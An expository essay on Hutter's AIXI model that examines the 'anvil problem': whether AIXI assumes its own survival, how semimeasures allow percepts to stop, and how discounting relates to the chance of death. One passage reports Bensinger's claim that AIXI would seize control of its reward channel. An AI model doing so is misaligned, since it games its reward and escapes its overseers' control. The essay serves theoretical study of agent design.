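# The Unending Action-Percept Cycle in AIXI and the Assumption of Immortality

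## How AIXI and its cycle of actions and percepts are defined

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines sequential decision theory, which studies how to act for the greatest expected gain when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a general method for assigning probabilities when they are unknown. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as an agent that plans with a belief about its surroundings and revises that belief as new observations come in. AIXI cannot be run on a computer, and in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) Hutter classed it as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. Theorists use it to study how an agent would behave if computing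 power were no obstacle.

Critics have long complained that AIXI takes its own survival for granted. AIXI repeatedly acts on its environment and receives observations from it, and they have concluded that it could never seriously consider that an anvil dropped on its hardware would end this cycle. Whether they are right depends on how AIXI and the cycle are defined.

### Actions, percepts and two machines

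The model divides time into discrete steps called cycles. In cycle t the agent sends out an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network, and its observations are readings from cameras and other sensors. The reward may come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. The numbers of possible actions and percepts are finite, so a finite amount of information passes in each cycle.

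The history is the alternating record of actions and percepts up to the present, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on. A policy is a function that takes the history of the first t − 1 cycles and returns the next action, a_t. (Leike also allows policies that give probabilities for several actions, but the difference doesn't affect what follows.) *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines the agent as this function and nothing else. The agent has no body or location, and its only memory is the history.

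An environment is a function that takes the history h and the latest action a_t and gives a probability for each possible next percept, written ν(e_t | h a_t). It must be chronological, which means that the probabilities for e_t never depend on actions the agent has yet to take. μ stands for the true environment and ν for any candidate. Hutter's early papers use y for the action and x for the percept, and his 2000 paper uses "credit" for the reward. The notation a_t and e_t is used in later work such as Leike's.

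*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent, p, writes its actions on a shared tape. The environment, q, reads them and writes percepts on a second shared tape, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape for its calculations. The heads on the shared tapes move in only one direction, and neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it.

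At the start of the first cycle, the work tapes are blank and every head is at the beginning of its tape. There is no percept to read yet, so p writes a_1. Then q reads a_1, calculates on its work tape, and writes the percept e_1, which consists of an observation and a reward. The first cycle ends when p has read e_1, and the two shared tapes together then hold the history a_1 e_1.

In the second cycle, p computes its next action from e_1 and anything stored on its work tape, and writes a_2 to the right of a_1. Then q reads a_2. It may also have stored a_1, so e_2 can depend on both actions. For example, pulling a lever in the first cycle can open a door in the second. Once q has written e_2 and p has read it, the third cycle starts from the history a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2.

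The agent p and the environment q are nearly symmetrical, and only the reward breaks the symmetry. Hutter's reason for this asymmetry is that people will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they will want to define what counts as good. The isolation between p and q is fully symmetrical, since neither can affect the other's work tape or program. They exchange only actions, which p sends to q, and percepts, which q sends to p.

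### The value of a policy, and AIμ

The agent aims to maximize its total reward over all the cycles that count, not just the next one. Hutter illustrates this with a series of chess games in which the agent receives a reward of 1 only at the end of a game it wins. An agent that considered only the reward from its next move would play very badly.

Suppose that the cycles that count run from 1 to some last cycle m, the lifetime. Fix a policy π and an environment ν, let h be the history so far, and let a be the action that π picks after h. The value of the policy is then

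V(h) = Σ_e ν(e | h a) · [ r + V(h a e) ]

where the sum runs over every percept e that might come next and r is the reward inside e. For each such percept, one takes its reward, adds the value of the history as it would stand afterwards, and weights the total by the probability of that percept. The definition refers to itself, but each step moves one cycle closer to m, and after cycle m the value is zero by stipulation. Leike's version also multiplies each reward by a discount factor, so that the sum can run over infinitely many cycles; the recursion has the same shape.

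Placing a maximum over actions in front of the sum gives the best policy. The calculation becomes a tree in which the agent's choices alternate with chance moves of the environment. At every branch the agent picks the best action for the history it would have there, so its plan specifies an action for every history that could arise.

AIμ is the policy with the highest value in the true environment μ. It is given μ from the start, so it doesn't need to learn it. As Hutter remarks, nothing in this part is new. It is ordinary decision theory with the whole history serving as the state. Each cycle makes the history longer, so no history can occur twice, and neither AIμ nor AIXI can rely on returning to a familiar situation.

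### The mixture ξ, and AIXI

AIXI does not have μ. It has a mixture, ξ (the Greek letter xi, from which the model gets the second half of its name), which is a weighted sum over all the hypotheses in a very large class:

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t), with w_ν = 2^(−K(ν))

The double bar separates the percepts from the actions, and the whole expression is the probability of receiving those percepts if the agent takes those actions. K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on a fixed universal Turing machine, a machine able to run every program. K is small for an environment with simple rules and large for one that takes a long list of special cases to specify.

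Each further bit of complexity K halves the weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, liken this to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Hutter's 2003 exposition leaves K out of the formula and instead sums over programs, weighting each by 2 to the minus its length. He explains in a footnote that the difference is cosmetic because every program has an equivalent whose length is about its K. The choice of universal machine matters even though it shifts K by at most a constant. Leike proved that an unlucky set of weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

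The class contains every chronological environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. These environments are semimeasures, so their probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1.

With ξ in place, the definition of AIXI takes one line. AIXI is the policy with the highest value under ξ, exactly as AIμ is the policy with the highest value under μ. No separate rule for learning is necessary, because learning falls out of the arithmetic of conditional probability. After a history h the weight of a hypothesis ν becomes

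w_ν(h) = w_ν · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) / ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t)

so a hypothesis gains weight when it gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave them a lower one. This is Bayes' rule. A deterministic hypothesis, one that allows only a single percept at each step, drops to zero the first time a different percept arrives. A hypothesis with chance in it merely loses some credit, as Leike points out.

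Hutter showed that if μ is computable, the predictions of ξ converge to those of μ along the history the agent actually experiences. But, as Leike stresses, an agent gets no evidence about what would have followed from actions it did not take, and in general it does not learn their value. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI still has a motive to explore, because actions that reduce uncertainty tend to bring more reward later, and an agent that plans over many cycles already counts that later reward when it chooses.

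### Two levers, two hypotheses, two cycles

A toy case makes the updating concrete. The agent faces two levers, left and right, and the only thing it perceives is a reward of 0 or 1. It will pull twice, so m = 2. In place of AIXI's infinite class it has just two hypotheses. Under ν_1 the left lever pays with probability 3/4 and the right one with probability 1/4. Under ν_2 the odds are the other way round. Say that the shortest program for ν_1 is 10 bits long and the shortest for ν_2 is 11. The weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−11), a ratio of two to one, and dividing both by their total gives 2/3 and 1/3. (Such a division changes no decision, since it multiplies every value by the same constant.)

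The left lever gives a reward on the first pull with probability 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/4 = 7/12, and the right lever with probability 5/12. Both levers are equally informative here, so the agent has nothing to gain from exploring and pulls left.

Suppose the reward is 0. Hypothesis ν_1 gave this percept a probability of 1/4, and ν_2 gave it 3/4. Multiplying the old weights by these probabilities gives 2/12 and 3/12. We divide both by their sum, 5/12, which is the probability the mixture had assigned to a reward of 0, and get the new weights, 2/5 and 3/5. After a single percept, ν_2 has more weight than the simpler ν_1. The right lever now has an 11/20 probability of giving a reward of 1, against 9/20 for the left, so the agent switches. Had the reward been 1, the weight of ν_1 would have risen to 6/7 and the agent would have stayed with the left lever.

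| | At the start | After left, reward 0 | After left, reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of ν_1 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 6/7 |
| Weight of ν_2 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/7 |
| Chance that left pays next | 7/12 | 9/20 | 19/28 |
| Chance that right pays next | 5/12 | 11/20 | 9/28 |

The recursion combines the two cycles. A reward of 1 on the first pull has probability 7/12 and contributes 1 plus the 19/28 the agent then expects from the second pull. A reward of 0 has probability 5/12 and contributes 0 plus 11/20. Weighted by these probabilities, the total is 29/24, or about 1.21. An agent that pulled left twice whatever happened would expect 7/6, or about 1.17, so being able to react to the first percept adds 1/24 to the expected reward. AIμ would expect 1.5 under either hypothesis because it would know from the start which lever was the good one.

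Under both hypotheses in this example, the agent receives a percept in the second cycle whichever lever it pulls first. This follows from how the example was set up and doesn't show whether the same is true of AIXI, whose class of hypotheses is far larger.

An assumption of survival could enter the definitions in several places. The cycle counter t increases by one each cycle, and nothing in it marks an end, although Hutter allows the exchange to last forever or for a finite number of cycles. The sum that defines value runs over percepts and has no term for a missing percept. The class of hypotheses may or may not include worlds in which percepts stop, and AIXI can give weight only to hypotheses in that class.

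The definitions also keep the agent separate from its environment. The policy is the same function in the millionth cycle as in the first, whatever the environment has done. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but does not suppose that the game is computing him. Leike grants that this separation describes a chess program well but is often false of agents in the real world, which are part of their environment and run on its physics. This raises the question of where, if anywhere, these definitions assume that the agent survives.

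## The anvil argument, premise by premise

The anvil argument began as a blog comment. A reader had written that, with enough computing time, one could build a working AI out of AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that caps the length of its programs and their running time in each cycle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of AI, disagreed. According to *Anvil Problem*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, he predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would both at some point drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens". He argued that neither could conceive of an outside event that would "change the computational structure of their own operations".

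Yudkowsky's reason concerns damage to the agent's thinking, so it would apply just as well to a blow that made AIXI stupid but left it running and receiving percepts. Rob Bensinger later centred the argument on the end of the percepts, in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In his story, somebody builds AIXI on a computer of unlimited power and rewards it for scientific discovery. It proves a better scientist than any human, so its makers let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its own head. AIXI had compared what it might perceive after the blow but had never considered that it might perceive nothing. Bensinger calls this flaw immortalism.

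Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, defended the charge in a dialogue with Xia, a fictional advocate of AIXI. He treats immortalism as one symptom of a deeper fault, which is that AIXI cannot suppose that its calculations are physical events in the world it is predicting. He calls this fault Cartesianism, after Descartes' separation of mind and matter. He lists two other symptoms. The first is that AIXI cares only about its own percepts, so it would seize control of its reward channel if it could. The second is that it would see no point in upgrading its hardware.

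Bensinger objects to AIXI's starting assumptions. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, and Bensinger would not count such a mistake of inexperience against AIXI. He claims that AIXI would keep making the mistake however much it had observed. Some of his critics reply that dropping the anvil is a mistake of inexperience, which any learner can make.

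### The argument in five steps

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bensinger set the argument out formally. Assembled from what they wrote, it goes as follows.

1. AIXI and its environment exchange actions and percepts in cycles, without end.
2. Every hypothesis AIXI weighs describes an exchange of this form, so in each of them percepts keep coming whatever the agent does.
3. AIXI therefore gives its own end a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.
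4. AIXI plans as if the same undamaged policy will choose all of its future actions.
5. So the danger of death cannot restrain AIXI, and it will drop the anvil for a small gain.

Xia tries to deny premise 1 by pointing out that Hutter allows the exchange to stop after a last cycle m. An AIXI that counts rewards only up to a fixed horizon doesn't care about anything that happens later, and Xia suggests that this is as good as being dead. Bensinger answers that the programmers choose the horizon in advance. If they set m to a million, AIXI plans for a million cycles, and an anvil that falls in cycle 500 does not change m. Giving AIXI a finite lifetime therefore doesn't give it the idea that its own actions could shorten that lifetime.

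Xia works hardest to repair premise 2. Xia first proposes adding a third symbol, 2, to percepts made of 0s and 1s, to stand for death. Bensinger objects that this changes nothing, because AIXI would predict a 2 as it predicts any other symbol and then go on predicting 0s and 1s after it. Xia then proposes either deleting every hypothesis in which anything other than a 2 follows a 2, or allowing programs that halt. Bensinger grants that AIXI could then represent an end, but replies that a program with a special rule for halting is longer than one without it, and that nothing in AIXI's past would favour the longer program.

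By this point in the dialogue, Bensinger has moved from claiming that AIXI cannot represent its own death to claiming that AIXI could represent it but would never strongly expect it. The first claim depends on which hypotheses are in the class, and Hutter's class includes semimeasures, which can leave some probability for no percept at all. The second depends on how much weight such hypotheses receive.

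In the comments on the post, Bensinger raised a further doubt about programs that halt. He thought such a program predicts the end of everything, including AIXI, rather than a world that continues without AIXI, which is what death means for a physical agent. A commenter called Cyan disagreed, writing that AIXI's predictions are about its percepts, but the hypotheses behind them are programs that can model a whole universe, including periods in which the agent no longer exists.

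Premise 3 follows from premise 2 by arithmetic. If every hypothesis gives the possible next percepts probabilities that add up to 1, then so does any weighted average of the hypotheses, and evidence changes only the weights. AIXI therefore assigns zero probability to receiving no percept, both at the start and after every possible history, including histories in which it watches anvils crush other agents. A commenter called matheist raised the case of two identical agents that meet. Another, cromulented, replied that the death of a twin does not stop the survivor's percepts, so to the survivor it is just one more percept. Matheist then strengthened the case by imagining several AIXItl agents in a room with cameras, mirrors and a way to read one another's percepts. They might work out that they are built alike. If an anvil then fell on one of them and the others read only garbage from it,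 they might conclude that they should stay away from anvils, though they would still be expecting garbage percepts rather than an end to percepts.

Premise 3 fails if premise 2 does. If even one hypothesis includes an ending, the initial probability of an ending is greater than zero, and evidence can then raise or lower it. In a reply to Cyan, Bensinger conceded that his criticism is very wrong if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

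Premise 4 does not depend on the first three. It comes from the recursion that defines value, which is calculated on the assumption that AIXI will also choose the best action in every later cycle. *Anvil Problem* notes that AIXI does not consider its own structure when it predicts its future actions. Xia suggests giving AIXItl more information about itself with a scanner that passes over its transistors and reports the state of each one as a 0 or a 1. Bensinger replies that even if AIXI learned to predict the scanner's readings perfectly, it would still assume that its future actions will come from a correct use of its present memories, because its defining equation has no other source of actions.

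### From certain survival to the anvil

A numerical example shows how much the conclusion depends on premise 3. Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 in each of the next 1,000 cycles, for a total of 500, and dropping the anvil would raise the first reward to 0.6. If AIXI is certain that the later rewards will stay the same, dropping the anvil raises the expected total to 500.1, so AIXI drops it.

Now let AIXI give a probability p to the percepts' stopping after the first cycle, and count the missing rewards as zero. Dropping the anvil is then worth

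0.6 + (1 − p) · 499.5

which is less than 500 once p exceeds about 1 in 5,000. In this case a very slight doubt about survival is enough to save AIXI's hardware. The argument needs p to be zero, or close to it.

Certain survival is still not enough to make AIXI drop the anvil, because its percepts could continue after the rewards stop. AIXI might consider the hypothesis that the anvil leads to a death-state, in which it receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. If the reward in that percept is 0, AIXI loses as much as if the percepts had stopped, so it has the same reason not to drop the anvil. Premises 1 to 3 all allow this hypothesis.

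Xia asks why AIXI could not foresee an endless run of zeros after the anvil, since a good predictor that saw 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 would think it quite likely that the next numbers are 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Bensinger answers that AIXI's history will look nothing like an orderly countdown. By the time it reaches the anvil, it will have a huge, complicated record in which every run of 0s eventually gave way to a 1 and every punishment eventually stopped. He thinks it extremely unlikely that the simplest program that reproduces this record would predict only 0s after the blow. Premise 5 therefore needs a claim about which programs are simplest, and the first four premises don't supply it.

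### Five meanings of "assumes immortality"

People who say that AIXI assumes its own immortality may mean any of five things: that the index of cycles has no end, that no hypothesis in AIXI's class has an ending, that AIXI learns from experience to expect survival, that it is indifferent to death, or that nothing can damage its policy. An agent can make one of these assumptions without the others.

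The earlier two-lever example shows that the length of the index is separate from what the hypotheses allow. That agent's index ended after two pulls, yet under both of its hypotheses a second percept was certain to arrive. If we add a hypothesis in which the left lever opens a trapdoor under the agent's hardware and no percept follows, the agent can consider its own end, even if the number of cycles that count is infinite.

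An agent whose hypotheses include endings may still become confident that it will survive. Suppose it starts with equal weights on two worlds, a safe one where a percept always arrives and a perilous one where each percept has only a 1/2 chance of arriving. After ten percepts, the agent favours the safe world by 1,024 to 1 and puts the chance of receiving no percept in the next cycle at about 1 in 2,050. It might behave much like an agent with no endings in its class, but new evidence could change its estimate. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the 2025 papers, made a related point about AIXI itself in a comment on Bensinger's post. Some of the machines in AIXI's class run for ever without producing further output, which amounts to an ending. Wyeth wrote that the probability of such an ending eventually approaches zero, but that it could still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

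Indifference concerns what an agent values. An older version of *Anvil Problem* summed up the whole difficulty by saying that AIXI "would not care" if an anvil was about to drop on its head. An agent could fully expect to die and not care, and *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes one way for this to happen. An AIXI-like agent is unsure which of two models of the world is true. Under Model 1, it believes that its outputs matter but does not care about the physical machine that produces them. Under Model 2, it does not want its machine destroyed, but it believes that it has no control over anything and so sees no way to affect the outcome.

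One might expect some belief in Model 2 to make the agent more careful. It does not, and a short calculation shows why. Let q be the probability of Model 1, let V_1(a) be the value of action a under that model, and let c be the value under Model 2, which is the same for every action. The agent then ranks its actions by

q · V_1(a) + (1 − q) · c

The second term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the ranking. As long as q is above zero, the agent acts exactly as it would if it were certain of Model 1, under which it is careless with its hardware. Conversely, an agent might rate an ending as the worst of all outcomes and still drop the anvil, because none of its hypotheses includes an ending.

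Damage to the policy is different again. A knock on the head can garble the calculation that links a robot's cameras to its motors while leaving both working. An agent might think it quite likely that its percepts will stop one day, yet assume that it will choose as well as ever until then. Conversely, a person who is sure she has an immortal soul may still refuse to drive after drinking because she knows that alcohol would impair her judgement.

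Other work has described agents that lack this protection. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, defined a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an imaginary agent, Emmy, who lives inside the environment she acts on. Emmy can improve herself, but she has to worry that a change meant as an improvement will alter her goals, which can't happen to AIXI as it is defined.

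AIXI might still learn to protect its hardware, even though its equation treats its policy as fixed and never allows for damage to it. A commenter on Bensinger's post, itaibn0, imagined one AIXI agent running on several machines that share data from different places. Whenever a machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place. The commenter thought AIXI could learn from this to reason sensibly about losing all its machines. He did not consider other changes to the agent, such as cut cables between the machines.

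Some of the five assumptions can hold while others fail, so each needs its own test against the definitions. The table lists the premise each assumption bears on and the section that examines it. The last row is the prediction itself, which could fail even if several of the assumptions hold.

| Claim about AIXI | Premise | Section |
|---|---|---|
| The index of cycles has no end | 1 | Whether the cycle has to go on for ever |
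| No hypothesis has an ending | 2 and 3 | Hypotheses in which the percepts stop |
| AIXI is indifferent to death | 5 | What AIXI expects to gain or lose when the percepts stop |
| AIXI learns to expect survival | 3 | What AIXI infers from having survived |
| Nothing can damage the policy | 4 | What the fixed boundary still rules out |
| AIXI will drop the anvil | 5 | Whether AIXI would drop the anvil |

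## Whether the cycle has to go on for ever

The first premise of the anvil argument is that AIXI and its environment exchange actions and percepts without end. In his 2003 exposition, Hutter allows this but doesn't require it, writing that the exchange continues "ad infinitum or for a finite number of cycles". The first value he defines counts rewards only up to a finite lifetime m. He assumes a finite m throughout the work because it avoids "various technical and philosophical problems".

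Hutter has in mind a lifetime of about 2^32 cycles, which is 136 years at one cycle per second. That is still far too short for the agent to try every possible action or receive every possible percept.

Later definitions of AIXI allow either an endless cycle or a finite lifetime. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives each cycle's reward a weight. The weights may stay above zero for ever, or they may drop to zero after some cycle m, which gives the agent a finite lifetime. Premise 1 is therefore true of only some versions of AIXI.

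### A lifetime fixed in advance

Bensinger replied that, in the versions with a finite lifetime, the programmers choose the lifetime m in advance, so nothing the agent does can shorten it. The formula for value supports his claim.

Value after cycle m is set to zero, so m − k + 1 cycles still count at the start of cycle k. That number falls by one each cycle, whether or not the agent has destroyed its hardware.

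A finite lifetime changes how the agent behaves. In the last cycle, m, only one reward is left to count, so the agent would wreck its hardware to make that reward slightly larger. But wrecking the hardware doesn't make the lifetime end any sooner, because m is fixed in advance.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent with a fixed lifetime as one that knows it will not care about any reward after cycle m. On this reading, m describes only what the agent cares about, so the interaction could continue after cycle m without changing the agent's choices up to then.

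To set m, the designers have to know how long the agent will run, and they usually don't. Hutter points out that people often decide how long to run an agent based on how well it is doing. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, he allows that the lifetime may be infinite. An obvious solution is to remove the limit and let the agent count its rewards for ever.

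### Why an agent with no last cycle may never collect its reward

Hutter objects to removing the limit because "immortal agents are lazy". In his example, an agent chooses each day between work, which earns no reward, and rest, which earns a reward of 1 if the agent has worked enough beforehand. After s days of work in a row, it can rest for s² days and receive a reward of 1 on each of them.

If the agent's lifetime is 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for the other 100, which earns 100. If it worked for 11 days, only 99 would be left for rest. If it worked for 9 days, it could rest for 81, then work for 4 and rest for 16, for a total of 97. Short stints do much worse. Hutter calculates that alternating two days of work with four of rest earns about two-thirds of the lifetime, or roughly 73.

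If there is no last day, the agent loses nothing by putting off its rest. After 10 days of work it can collect 100 days of rest, but one more day of work would raise this to 121, and another would raise it to 144. The agent therefore works every day for ever, and its total reward is zero, the worst possible result.

AIμ fails in this way even though it has the rule from the start, so the way AIXI learns isn't the cause. Hutter expected that AIXI would probably fail the same way once it had learned the rule.

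*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a simpler case, which we can picture as a button that gives a reward only the first time the agent presses it. Pressing it in cycle k gives a reward of (k − 1)/k, so the reward rises towards 1 the longer the agent waits. An agent with a lifetime of 110 cycles presses the button in cycle 110 and receives 109/110, but an agent with no last cycle never presses it.

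Having the agent look only a fixed number of cycles ahead doesn't help. Suppose it always counts the present cycle and the next one. In cycle 10, pressing the button would earn 9/10, while waiting until cycle 11 would earn 10/11, so the agent waits. In cycle 11 it compares 10/11 with 11/12 and waits again. Its horizon is always two cycles away, so it never reaches a last cycle. Lattimore and Hutter describe a similar agent that keeps putting off its reward and ends up with nothing.

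In both of Hutter's examples, the agent fails because of how it adds up rewards. Nothing in either example threatens the agent, so it isn't wrong about its survival, and an agent that really was immortal would make the same mistake. The examples give a reason to limit or discount the sum of rewards, but they don't show that AIXI would ignore a falling anvil.

### Discounting as a chance of survival

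The usual remedy is geometric discounting, which multiplies the reward in cycle k by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A given reward is then worth less the longer the agent waits for it. If γ is 0.95, the agent does best to press the button in cycle 5, because after that the discount takes away more than the rising reward adds. Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent plans. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) puts the limit at about 1/(1 − γ) cycles, which is 20 cycles when γ is 0.95.

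One reason Hutter gives for discounting is that the agent may die. He writes that geometric discounting is appropriate if the agent has a probability γ of surviving each cycle. A short derivation shows why.

Suppose that the agent's chance of surviving each cycle is γ, whatever it has done and whatever has happened so far, and that it receives no more percepts once it dies. The probability that it receives a percept in cycle k is then γ multiplied by itself k times, or γ^k. Let R_k be the reward that some policy would expect in cycle k if survival were certain. If rewards after death count as zero and there is no discounting, the policy's expected total is

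Σ_k (probability of surviving through cycle k) · R_k = Σ_k γ^k · R_k

The right-hand side is also the discounted value of the same policy for an agent that cannot die. Since this holds for every policy, a mortal agent that doesn't discount and an immortal agent that does will make the same choices. For example, if the reward is 1 in every cycle and γ is 0.95, the mortal agent collects 19 rewards on average before it dies, and the immortal agent's endless stream of rewards has a discounted value of 19.

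*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) states the equivalence for every policy and every action in every situation, and credits it to Lattimore and Hutter. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) extends it to dangers that change over time by adding a terminal state to the environment, which the agent enters at a rate that depends on time. Each reward is then weighted by the probability that the agent has not yet reached the terminal state when the reward arrives.

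Other discounts can also be read as chances of survival. A finite lifetime is the extreme case, in which the agent is certain to survive through cycle m and then die. Hutter's 2006 paper also considers the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), under which an agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Under this reading, an agent that has survived cycle k has a probability of k/(k + 2) of surviving the next one. This probability is 1/3 after the first cycle and 0.98 after cycle 98.

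*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* considers an agent that knows the danger in its world is constant but not how great it is. If its belief about the rate of danger follows an exponential distribution with mean κ, its chance of surviving for a time t is 1/(1 + κt). Weighting future rewards by this chance gives hyperbolic discounting, which some economists have used to explain why people change their plans as a reward gets closer. The weights fall quickly at first and more slowly later, because an agent that has survived a long time was probably never in much danger.

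One could take the equivalence as a reply to the anvil argument. An AIXI that discounts behaves exactly like an agent that thinks it might die in any cycle, so it seems wrong to say that AIXI plans as if it were immortal.

### The same discount for every action

The equivalence holds only if every policy faces the same danger. The discount γ^k depends only on the cycle number, so an agent that drops an anvil on its hardware discounts its next reward as much as an agent that doesn't.

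In the earlier anvil example, AIXI expected a reward of 0.5 in every cycle, and dropping the anvil would raise the first reward to 0.6. Suppose again that AIXI expects the later percepts to be the same whichever it does, and let d_k be the weight on the reward in cycle k. The two actions are then worth

leaving the anvil: 0.5·d_1 + 0.5·d_2 + 0.5·d_3 + …

dropping the anvil: 0.6·d_1 + 0.5·d_2 + 0.5·d_3 + …

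The difference in favour of dropping the anvil is 0.1·d_1, which is positive as long as the first reward counts at all. AIXI would therefore drop the anvil whether the weights came from a finite lifetime, a geometric discount or a hyperbolic one. With a geometric discount of γ = 0.5, it would act as though it had an even chance of dying in every cycle, yet it would treat dropping the anvil as no more dangerous than leaving it alone.

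Heavy discounting can even make an agent more reckless. Suppose that AIXI does expect the anvil to cut off all later reward. Dropping it is then worth 0.6γ, and leaving it is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ). AIXI drops the anvil if γ is below 1/6 and leaves it alone if γ is higher. This is because an agent that expects to die soon anyway gives up little expected reward by destroying itself.

The agent can see that the anvil in particular is deadly only if its own chance of survival depends on what it does. That chance might be 0.99 if the agent leaves the anvil alone and 0 if it drops the anvil. These probabilities belong in the hypotheses that the agent weighs. Designers can't put them in the discount, because they describe how the world responds to an action, and the agent may have to learn them. Martin and colleagues include them in the hypotheses by defining death as a percept that fails to arrive,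 with a probability that can depend on the agent's latest action.

Lattimore and Hutter mention that an agent can do without a discount, since the environment can include both a preference for early rewards and the risk of waiting for later ones. *Universal Intelligence* drops the discount by considering only environments where total reward is always finite.

In his first paper on AIXI, from 2000, Hutter conflated the two kinds of ending. He assumed that a system's survival in each cycle is proportional to the credit, or reward, it has earned so far. The ending would then depend on what the system does, since one that performed badly would be more likely to die. But the discount he derived from this assumption, e^(−λk), depends only on the cycle number k and a constant λ, so it is the same however much credit the system has earned. By 2003 he had replaced the assumption with a constant survival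 probability γ per cycle, which does fit the formula.

The 2003 exposition also describes a death that the agent could have prevented. A robot that doesn't recharge in time runs perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then suddenly stops. Hutter represents this death as part of the robot's environment, which gives it zero reward from then on, rather than through the lifetime or the discount. He worried that the robot would have too little time to learn to recharge, and concluded that it would need some built-in ability to keep itself alive.

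Whether the cycles go on for ever makes little difference to the anvil argument, because neither m nor γ can represent a death that the agent causes. Hutter's definition of AIμ requires the probabilities of the possible next percepts to add up to 1 after every history. An AIμ agent with a lifetime of m = 10 is therefore guaranteed a percept in each of its ten cycles, even if it drops an anvil on its hardware in the third. It cannot consider dying before the tenth cycle ends.

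By contrast, the two-lever agent with the trapdoor hypothesis could consider its own end even if the numbering of its cycles had no limit. The anvil argument therefore doesn't need premise 1, but it does need premise 2, the claim that percepts keep coming under every hypothesis AIXI considers.

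## Hypotheses in which the percepts stop

Premise 2 is false of AIXI as Hutter defined it. AIXI's class includes hypotheses under which it receives, say, ten percepts and then no more. They are included because some computer programs stop printing and no algorithm can identify all of them, which has nothing to do with death.

### Why the class has to include them

Each hypothesis corresponds to a program that reads actions and prints percepts. In the simpler case without actions, the program only prints 0s and 1s. Leike runs such programs on a monotone Turing machine, which writes its output in one direction and cannot change a symbol once it is written. If the machine's input is a series of coin flips, ν(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x. Every such machine gives a semimeasure in this way, and every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below comes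 from such a machine.

The machine may stop printing at any point. For example, a program that goes through the whole numbers and prints a 0 each time it finds an even prime will print one 0, for the number 2, and then search forever. Its output begins with 0, so ν(0) = 1, but it begins with neither 00 nor 01, so the probabilities of the second symbol add up to 0.

No algorithm can separate all such programs from those with endless output, although some are easy to recognise, such as one that searches for a second even prime. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P without printing anything, then prints 0s forever if P halts. Q's output is endless exactly when P halts. An algorithm that identified the programs with endless output would therefore also determine which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that we have to accept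 all semimeasures as predictors, including those whose probabilities sum to less than 1.

Martin and colleagues note that the halting problem also rules out avoiding the sorting with a single measure that covers every computable hypothesis and that a program can approximate from below. An argument that Leike uses to prove that Solomonoff's mixture is incomputable shows why. Suppose such a measure existed. Its probabilities for a 0 and a 1 would add up to 1, so a lower bound on one would give an upper bound on the other, and a program could compute both to any accuracy. A second program could then always print whichever symbol has the lower probability. The measure would give the first t symbols of this output a probability of at most 2^(−t). But because a program produces the output, the measure must cover it with some fixed weight w, and the output's probability can never fall below w. If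 w is 2^(−20), the two requirements contradict each other at the 21st symbol.

A mixture of semimeasures avoids the contradiction because computing it doesn't require knowing which programs have stopped. One runs all the programs in parallel and adds each program's weight to the total for a string x once that program has printed x, so the totals never decrease. A program that gets stuck after printing x adds its weight to the total for x but not to the total for any longer string, so the total for x ends up larger than the totals for x0 and x1 combined.

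This is why AIXI's class consists of semimeasures, as it does in Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). The mixture ξ is then also a semimeasure rather than a measure. Hutter took semimeasures from Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Martin and colleagues remark that nobody had given semimeasures an interpretation suited to an agent that acts until their 2016 paper. Endings entered AIXI as a by-product of computability theory, and the proposal that they represent death came later.

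### The percept that does not come

Semimeasure loss is the probability left over for no percept at all. After a history h and an action a, it is

L_ν(h a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h a)

where the sum runs over every possible next percept.

Martin and colleagues illustrate the loss with an agent that has two actions. Action a is safe and always produces the percept e, so the sum is 1 and the loss is 0. Action a' is a jump off a cliff. No percept follows it, so every term in the sum is 0 and the loss is 1.

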